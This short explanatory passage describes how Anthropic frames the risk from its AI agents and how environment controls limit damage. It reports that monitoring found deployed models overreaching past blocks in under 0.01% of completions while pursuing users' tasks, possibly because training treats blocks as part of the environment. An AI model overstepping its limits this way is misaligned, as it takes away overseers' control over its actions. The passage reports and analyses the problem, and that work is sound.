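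Anthropic divides the risk from its agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain more access. Controlling the agent's environment can limit that damage even when training fails.

Anthropic monitored deployed models and found overreach in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In these cases the models were trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of their own. Training that rewards finishing a task and treats a block as just another part of the environment would favour such overreach, though it could also have other causes.
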